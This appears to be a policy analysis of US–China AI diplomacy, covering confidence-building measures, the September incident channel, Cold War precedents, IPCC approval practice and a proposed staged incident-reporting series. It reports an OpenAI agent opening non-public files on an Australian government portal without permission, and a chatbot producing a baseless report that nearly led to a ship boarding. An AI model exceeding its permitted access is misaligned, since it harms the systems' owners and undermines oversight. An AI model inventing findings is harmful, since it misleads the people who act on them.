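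The seniority of the participants also limits what a meeting can achieve. The officials in Geneva could have worked out details but lacked the authority to settle much, while the presidents in Shenzhen had that authority but left the details out. In Lima, officials prepared at length before leaders made a decision, and that meeting produced the clearest commitment of the six.

None of these meetings produced a commitment that would have required much sacrifice to keep. Neither power gave up a chip, a model or a weapon it wanted. This is the strongest argument for technical agendas, because if governance talks yield only promises that are easy to keep, a reliable test for dangerous capabilities may be worth more than another declaration. But a technical meeting avoids this failure only because no one there asks for such sacrifices.

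Singer's own proposal is narrow but not purely scientific. He wants the two governments to start with how to test models for extreme risks, while withholding the prompts that extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. The aim would be to guard against misuse that neither government can contain alone. Similarly, participants in the forum described by Tanner and colleagues expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents caused by open-weight models or reporting AI risks that could spread through the financial system.

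## Are confidence-building measures a workable middle ground?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has been willing to give up chips, models or weapons at an AI meeting. A confidence-building measure (CBM) doesn't require that, because it gives each side information about the other without limiting what either may build. A navy that announces an exercise can still hold it, but its neighbor knows why the ships have left port. The United States and China have already agreed on one such measure for AI, a channel for reporting incidents. It could help keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but it would do little to stop either country from building a system it can't control.

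### From voluntary notice to inspection

The Cold War governments that developed confidence-building measures worried about wars nobody intended. Large military exercises look much like preparations for an attack, and a government that waits to find out which it is facing may lose the chance to defend itself.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years in which their warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. The agreement barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shining searchlights at their bridges. Ships used agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and each government gave several days' warning of exercises that could endanger shipping. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement restricted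 how crews behaved, but it did not limit how many ships either side could build. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that dangerous encounters had become less common. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

On land, governments started with voluntary notices. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce their largest military maneuvers in Europe. They had no way to check each other's notices, and in 1981 the Soviet Union left the number of troops out of its notice for Zapad-81, a huge exercise near Poland during a political crisis there. The same 35 states agreed to much stricter rules in Stockholm in 1986.

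| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Warning | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host chose to invite them | Compulsory invitations from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Within 36 hours of a request, with no right to refuse |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 kilometers wide along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |

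Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first one near Minsk in August 1987. In 12 years, confidence-building measures had developed into a form of verification. This was easier than it would be for AI, because inspectors can count tanks and satellites can photograph them.

### What the AI proposals require

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied this history to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that an autonomous ship or drone might do something its commanders hadn't expected, and that a rival would assume they had ordered it. They proposed a version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous vehicles, along with markings to show how much a vehicle can do on its own. They also suggested keeping such vehicles out of agreed areas and keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control, which are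 both closer to red lines than to notices.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues turned to AI companies in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. They discussed six measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- published descriptions of models and their limits
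- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint exercises, including attempts to make a model misbehave
- sharing datasets and tests

Governments couldn't carry out many of these measures without the companies that develop the models.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, began by studying the risks. In reports from 2022 onward, its researcher Ioana Puscas separated failures of the technology from its effects on international security, such as miscalculation and the spread of weapons. The distinction matters when choosing a measure, because better test methods might prevent a failure but wouldn't help a rival government judge whether an intrusion already under way was deliberate.

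Tsinghua's security studies center (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva, held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 at which Chinese and European experts discussed specific cases. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which a military AI system misidentifies a civilian ship. The participants noted that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate after such a mistake. They wanted to work first on technical problems such as bias and unreliability, then on exchanging information about incidents. They also recommended inviting defense and foreign-policy officials as observers, which would bring these track two talks closer to track 1.5.

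Something like the ship scenario may already have happened. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. It produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, a person checking the chatbot's report prevented the crisis, and a hotline would have mattered only if the troops had boarded. Washington would also have had little reason to report a mistake that Beijing hadn't noticed.

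The most recent proposals come from Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua center. She suggests that the two governments explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and identify types of critical infrastructure to protect. She thinks it may be more practical to begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and develop them into a fuller crisis system later.

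The table shows what some of these measures would require.

| Measure | Source | What the parties would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters with autonomous vehicles | Horowitz and Scharre | Agree on safe behavior and program vehicles to follow it |
| Markings that show autonomy | Horowitz and Scharre | Reveal something about how their vehicles work |
| Incident sharing | Shoker and colleagues | Collect reports from companies and remove secrets |
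| Published model descriptions | Shoker and colleagues | Have companies disclose capabilities, limits and test results |
| Joint exercises | Shoker and colleagues | Let a rival watch how their own experts work |
| Exchanges about military AI failures | CISS | Admit to faults in systems the armed forces may be using |
| List of unacceptable cyber activities | Xiao | Agree on protected targets and trace attacks well enough to notice a breach |
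| Emergency contact points | Xiao | Name an office and keep it staffed |

Contact points are the easiest measure here to adopt, and close to what the two governments chose. A negative list would be voluntary, but a government that signed one would still be accepting a limit on its own hackers. It would also have trouble proving that a rival had broken the list, since intelligence agencies work hard to hide who is behind an attack.

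### The channel agreed in September

The two governments described their agreement in nearly the same words. In its fact sheet, the White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times. Mint reported that the ministry, when asked about Trump's preferred term, said it respected the American wording, but it kept using its own.

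Neither text defines an incident. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, and Stanciuc reported the next day that Beijing hadn't said whether it accepted. According to Huxiu, the two sides haven't settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and China insists on reciprocity so that Washington can't set the threshold alone. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

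The experts VOA interviewed had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

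A more detailed Chinese commentary, from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, what information they share, and what happens if one of them doesn't report. The last item goes beyond an ordinary CBM because it would attach a consequence to not reporting. It might also be more than Washington would accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

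Little about the channel had become public by late November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the US and China were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but other news organizations reported the same speech. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen didn't clarify either point. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would take place on November 27.

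The unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI shows why a written definition matters. Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions, while the Chinese news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. A duty officer deciding whether to wake a minister needs a single definition, even if leaders can accept two versions of the principle.

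### A notification rule applied to the Australian portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. It is unclear how Washington would have persuaded Beijing that this was an accident if the portal had been Chinese. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

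A simple rule for such a case might work like this:

- Trigger: an AI system operated from one country gets into a non-public government or critical-infrastructure system in the other without permission, whether or not it does any damage.
- Who must know: the company tells its own government's contact point within 24 hours of discovering the intrusion. That office tells its counterpart within another 72 hours, or immediately if the intrusion is continuing.
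- What they report: when it happened, which systems and files the agent reached, whether it still has access, how the other side can recognize its traffic, and whether any government agency was directing it. They can leave out the model's weights and training methods.
- Follow-up: within 30 days, the first government explains the cause and what the company has changed.

Whether this case calls for a notice depends on the trigger. It would under Triolo's suggestion but probably not under Chan's, because opening some files isn't a disruption like a hospital shutdown. The American proposal covers only threats to national security, so officials could argue over whether the contents of the files qualified. A low threshold therefore seems better at first, even if it produces some trivial notices. Officials would get practice and could raise the threshold later.

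OpenAI discovered what its agent had done between August 1 and August 31, which was 44 to 74 days after the intrusion, and told Australia 10 to 40 days later. Under the rule above, Australia would have been told within four days of the discovery, 6 to 36 days sooner. But most of the delay came before the discovery, so at least 44 days would still have passed in which nobody could have warned anyone.

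A fast hotline is therefore less important than companies monitoring their own agents. Both governments would first need to pass domestic laws requiring companies to record what their agents do, check those records and report incidents. Lee and Hedlin write that some American states have passed incident-reporting laws, but that federal bills have stalled in Congress. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive reports of hacks and other AI incidents, though it isn't a regulator and can't compel anyone to send them. The US government might also need new legal authority to pass a company's confidential report to China, and the company would want its trade secrets protected.

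China's problems are different. Some of the agencies that share oversight of AI there lack technical staff, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, Delo's Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article. Many of the best-qualified experts work at research institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. An office in Beijing might receive an American warning it couldn't evaluate, and the office responsible for warning Washington might never hear about an accident at a Chinese laboratory.

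The governments could take some steps without a law, such as naming contact points, agreeing on a reporting form and practicing with invented incidents. They could also decide what to do about open-weight models, which the rule above covers only partly. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and it breaks into an American hospital's computers, Chinese companies may not know about it, and Chinese officials would then have nothing to report.

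### Unanswered calls and false notices

A channel is useless if nobody answers, and China has a record of not answering. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two navies' maritime safety meetings, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and didn't resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. AFP's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025) also notes that military channels between the two countries have at times fallen out of use.

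The American and Soviet record is more encouraging. In an essay excerpted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl notes that leaders used the 1963 hotline during the Six-Day War and later crises. He wants to combine that model with the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, under which each superpower promised to tell the other at once about a nuclear accident that might cause a detonation. The 1971 agreement is the better model for AI because it specifies when officials must call. With only a hotline, they have to decide whether to call during a crisis, when calling may look weak.

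Recent military contacts suggest that disputes over technology don't necessarily stop this kind of work. Chinese and US officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai talks opened two days after the US tightened its chip rules. Disputes over Taiwan have been a much greater threat to such channels, and AI officials couldn't assume that theirs would be exempt.

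Beijing might also keep quiet about an accident of its own. On Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed how China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information after a major AI incident. American companies have reasons to keep quiet too. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists competitive pressure and the absence of private companies from the talks among the reasons to doubt that anyone would use the alert system.

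A notice can also be a lie. A government could attack a power grid with AI and blame a runaway agent. To see how much a notice is worth, suppose officials find a foreign agent in their grid and think an attack and an accident are equally likely. They expect their rival to report 90% of its accidents, and to disguise 20% of its attacks as accidents. These figures are made up, but the calculation works the same way with others. If a notice arrives, the chance that it was an attack falls to:

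(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

If no notice arrives, the chance rises to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

A channel for reporting accidents can be reassuring even if a rival sometimes abuses it. But it also makes silence alarming, when the silence may only mean that a company hasn't told its own government yet. If the rival learns of and reports only 30% of its accidents, silence should raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 50% to 53%. Officials who assume that the rival's reporting works well would wrongly treat silence as near proof of an attack. Before relying on a channel, the two governments should tell each other honestly how much their companies report to them. They could also make lying harder by including technical details in each notice that the victim can compare with its own records.

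### Can notices replace limits?

People who want binding limits worry instead that CBMs will satisfy governments that ought to do more. An official can announce a hotline and appear to have dealt with AI risk while every laboratory carries on as before. Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants the US and Chinese governments to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Governments use an incident channel only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if a model has already copied itself beyond anyone's reach.

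This objection is right about what CBMs can't do, but it assumes that limits are achievable. Chris McGuire, who doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September results, told a panel that dialogue could still serve as a confidence-building measure. If he is right, refusing a hotline wouldn't produce a treaty. CBMs could also help governments choose limits, because governments need a record of accidents to know which limits would have prevented them. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without reports, nobody can build up the cases needed to understand how the risks are changing.

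Whether CBMs lead to arms control is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from the late 1980s. The Stockholm rules took effect in January 1987, and that December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with much more intrusive inspections than Stockholm's. A treaty limiting tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe followed in 1990. By then, officers on both sides had let foreign inspectors onto their bases without disaster.

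But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations and lower military spending, which could explain both the inspections and the treaties. Earlier cases are no clearer. The superpowers signed the hotline agreement less than two months before the 1963 test ban, and both followed the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement a day before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so it can't have led to that treaty.

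The US and China have made no such progress. They have had their maritime safety agreement for 28 years and still have no treaty limiting each other's forces. The European measures didn't prevent war. In February 2022, Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia about the troops massing near Ukraine's border. Russia didn't answer and invaded less than two weeks later.

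## How can a neutral host link technical work to governance?

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but their agreement doesn't define an incident. Scientists could draft a definition, but only governments can require companies to use it. A neutral host that wants its meetings to affect such decisions has to connect scientists with officials without letting the officials rewrite the science or drive each other out of the meetings.

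### Four designs

| Design | Example | How it protects the technical work | How results reach decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | The first Singapore meeting, in 2025 | No government negotiates over the text | Officials read it if they choose to |
| A scientific body paired with a political one | The UN's climate panel and its climate talks | Scientists assess the evidence, and governments bargain elsewhere | Negotiators receive a formal report |
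| A technical group with a treaty-related mandate | The Group of Scientific Experts on test-ban monitoring | Diplomats keep the treaty questions | Negotiators can put the group's design into a treaty |
| One series that widens by stages | The Singapore meetings since 2026 | Contested subjects wait until earlier work is done | Participants move from research to advice, and perhaps later to rules |

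Keeping technical work strictly separate from governance is safest for scientists, but a finding then affects policy only if someone in a ministry looks for it. A mandate from governments solves that problem, if they will grant one. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that a mandate is stronger when the participating countries explicitly agree to it. Washington and Beijing could give a modest mandate by asking a host's experts to define what counts as an incident for their new channel, while deciding for themselves when to use the channel.

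The early AI summits show how a series can build on its own results. In Seoul in 2024, governments got companies to promise to present their risk-management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris. But Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that the broader French agenda could draw the series into disputes like those over social media. A host can widen an agenda by adding subjects or by taking one subject further, from research toward a rule. Taking one subject further is more useful here because each meeting can use what the last one produced.

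### What pairing won and lost at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known case of pairing technical work with governance. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research for its 195 member countries, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Governments negotiate what to do in separate UN climate talks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) describes the IPCC's reports as "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that the scientists can explain what different policies would lead to without choosing among them.

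Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report, leave the writing to the authors, and comment on a draft. Then they meet for about a week to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists rely on. De Pryck, who attended IPCC sessions for years, explains in *Governmental Approval* how this works. Delegates go through the summary line by line while the authors judge whether each proposed change fits the evidence. If a few countries object, they may huddle with the authors at the back of the room. Harder disputes go to a smaller group led by two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

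Governments "accept" the full chapters as balanced and complete without negotiating each line, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Later changes are limited mainly to keeping the chapters consistent with the approved summary. Political editing therefore mostly affects the summary, and anyone who suspects it can compare the summary with the chapters.

The main benefit is that a government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC report will find it awkward to dispute it in the climate talks. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited the reports.

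Ownership can extend to findings that governments dislike. In 2013 the authors wanted to include the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people emit over time. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*. The authors had heard about the objections in advance and prepared their chapter for them. Governments approved the passage, though only after all the others.

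The drawbacks of approval are harder to measure because people remember the worst fights. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared drafts of eight summaries with the final versions. All eight got longer, by 17% to 53%. In the summary they studied most closely, the IPCC authors made 598 of the 886 changes before the approval session began, mostly to make the text clearer and more rigorous.

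The serious losses came where the text touched on ongoing negotiations. Mach and colleagues found that a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The same summary lost three figures that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. Another summary lost an entire box on the aim of the UN climate convention, although a similar box in a third summary grew. A journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that in 2023 Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but that the line was left out after Saudi Arabia objected.

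Authors have some power to resist governments, because a summary is of little use if the scientists who wrote it disown it. De Pryck recounts how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, then became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

Approving an IPCC summary doesn't commit a government to act on it or to stay in the IPCC. After approving a 2018 summary, the United States put on record that this didn't mean it endorsed every finding. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing language that would have "welcomed" the report. In January 2026 the United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, left the panel.

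The link to negotiations has also delayed the science. The next three reports could feed into a review of climate action that ends in 2028. Some governments want all three finished by then, while others, including India, Saudi Arabia and Russia, want some of them later. Those asking for more time say scientists in poorer countries need it to contribute. Their critics suspect oil producers of stalling. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the members failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable, a decision that one of the scientists in charge said normally takes minutes. In December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

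An AI host could copy the division between chapters and summary, letting governments negotiate the short summary while scientists keep control of the chapters. It should set the publication dates before anyone knows whom the findings will embarrass. The UN has paired a scientific panel with the Global Dialogue, but this arrangement has a different timing problem because the panel has a three-year remit and the dialogue has only one more session.

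Some researchers would instead reduce the IPCC's political role. De Pryck cites proposals to send the most controversial questions to separate bodies free from government influence. That would protect uncomfortable findings, but governments could dismiss a summary more easily if they no longer shared ownership of it. The International AI Safety Report already gives its experts full control, and the United States declined to support the 2026 edition.

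### The host's choices

The host first has to decide whom to invite to each meeting. Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of countries with advanced AI, along with the leading developers, to discuss the governance of the most capable systems. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. This keeps the core group small, but it leaves out poorer countries whose hospitals and power grids are exposed to the same accidents. The host could send them drafts and publish its replies to their comments.

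Who attends, and in what capacity, should depend on the task. Private experts, who commit nobody, are the right people to draft a definition. A reporting rule also needs people who know what their agencies can do. The Asia Society piece warns that if agencies can't evaluate models or set thresholds, support from national leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The mismatch in Geneva in 2024 is a good reason to exchange names and job titles before setting the agenda. Kimmel also suggests a public call for comments, like one Washington issued in 2026 for a new trade board with China. A host could use such a call to find expertise outside its usual contacts.

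Officials can start as observers, because an official who has to speak early may feel obliged to take a position and then defend it for years. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security studies center have held unofficial talks on AI and national security, which helped prepare the Geneva meeting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Brookings says these talks could explore new issues before governments had fully developed their positions. Once the meetings turn to practical questions, such as which office would receive a warning at night, officials should speak because nobody else can answer. The IPCC's experience suggests that officials should have less say over the findings.

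A host doesn't have to publish everything people said. In October 2025, American and Chinese experts held four days of off-the-record talks on the digital economy in Beijing. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) gives their joint recommendations and the names of both delegations. Readers can see who endorsed the text but not who made concessions. A host could add a list of unresolved disagreements, without names, so that readers don't assume the delegations agreed on issues the text leaves out. It could also send sensitive test details only to government institutes.

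The host should also rule out, in writing, discussion of details that could help anyone build a more dangerous system. In *Topics for Track IIs*, the research group IAPS considers sharing lessons from risk assessments and outside audits unlikely to reveal such details. Brookings recommends starting with narrowly defined risks, such as AI help with cyberattacks or weapons, and exchanging methods for testing them.

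Deciding when to widen the agenda is the hardest of these choices. Velasco and colleagues favor a roadmap covering several years, in which the past, current and next hosts work together and experts hold technical meetings between summits. A roadmap reassures governments that nobody will surprise them with a treaty, but it also gives opponents time to organize. Tying each step to a result would be better than tying it to a date. For example, officials could take up a rule once the experts have a definition that works on real cases.

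### Does a wider agenda pay?

A rough formula can help a host compare agendas:

Value = *p* × *q* × *r* − *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the parties stay, and *q* is the chance that governments or companies adopt the result if the parties stay. The benefit of adoption is *r*, measured on a scale where 100 points means eliminating the risk of an AI catastrophe. The damage to existing channels is *d*, on the same scale. All the numbers below are invented.

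| | Technical agenda | Governance agenda, adoption unlikely | Governance agenda, adoption likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties stay (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Result adopted (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Risk reduced (*r*) | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Damage (*d*) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Value** | **1.8** | **0.7** | **3.1** |

The technical agenda scores higher than the governance agenda if the chance of adoption is 5%, and lower if it is 15%. They tie at just under 10%. Attendance, which hosts worry about most, matters less in this example. If the chance of adoption stays at 5%, the governance agenda scores only 1.5 even when everyone is certain to stay. Removing all the damage to other channels instead would raise its score only to 1.2. The benefit of adoption would have to nearly double, from 40 to about 77, to change the ranking by itself.

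Nobody knows whether the chance of adoption is closer to 5% or 15%. In the poll by Kimmel, the former US officials thought a productive official dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll was small, and a productive dialogue is easier to achieve than adoption. The 40-point estimate is no better supported, since nobody has measured how much a given rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

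The formula also treats the two agendas as rivals, though technical work can make a later rule easier to adopt. If a year of technical work raised the chance of adopting a rule from 5% to 15%, a host should usually do that work first and then widen the agenda. A staged series depends on technical work having this effect, and the test-ban record is mixed. Negotiators in the 1990s could use a monitoring network that experts had already tested, but thirty years earlier better seismology hadn't settled the argument over inspections. Waiting is also risky because dangerous systems could arrive before a rule is adopted.

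### A three-year series on incident reporting

Incident reporting is a good subject for a staged series because both governments have already accepted the principle, which should make adoption more likely than for most rules. But the benefit would be smaller, probably closer to 4 points than 40, because a warning comes after something has gone wrong. The series and its numerical targets are hypothetical.

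In the first year, the goal is a shared definition of incidents that deserve a warning. About 30 researchers from companies, universities and government institutes attend as individuals, while officials observe. American and Chinese teams separately review the same 20 past incidents, including the OpenAI agent's entry into the Australian portal, and decide which deserve a warning. They then compare answers, revise the definition and try again on new cases.

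The teams can build on existing work. The OECD has a classification of AI incidents, and New York and California have already coordinated their definitions, according to Tanner and colleagues. The host publishes the definition along with the cases on which the teams still disagreed.

The series is failing if the teams still disagree on more than a quarter of the cases after revising the text, or if they agree only by using a word like "serious" that everyone can interpret in their own way.

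In year two, officials who would handle a real warning join the researchers for a two-day exercise. In one invented incident, an agent run by a company in one country gets into a hospital network in the other. In another, someone in a third country uses a downloaded model to break in. In a third, the warning is a lie that disguises an attack.

The organizers record how long each warning takes to pass from a company to its government and then to a foreign government, and whether the recipient can use it to find the intruder. They publish the delays and their causes, but leave out details that would help an attacker.

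It would be a bad sign if governments sent researchers in place of the duty officers or asked for the script beforehand, because the exercise would then not test how the officers respond without preparation.

In year three, the meetings turn to drafting a notification rule. Officials now speak, and the researchers advise them on whether a company could detect each proposed trigger. The draft specifies what companies must report, how quickly, and to which office. Where governments disagree about a number, the draft includes both options. The host then passes it to the US–China dialogue, because only the two governments can adopt it.

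A crisis could interrupt any of these stages. When China broke off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, it suspended climate talks too, as Kimmel recalls. The host should get everyone to agree at the start that the private experts will keep meeting if officials have to withdraw.

The third year has failed if neither government names an office to receive warnings, or if both refuse to try the draft for six months. Deleting the reporting deadline to get agreement would also be a failure, even if everyone signed. After any of these failures, the host should say publicly that there is no rule and run the exercise again to find out which part the governments couldn't accept.
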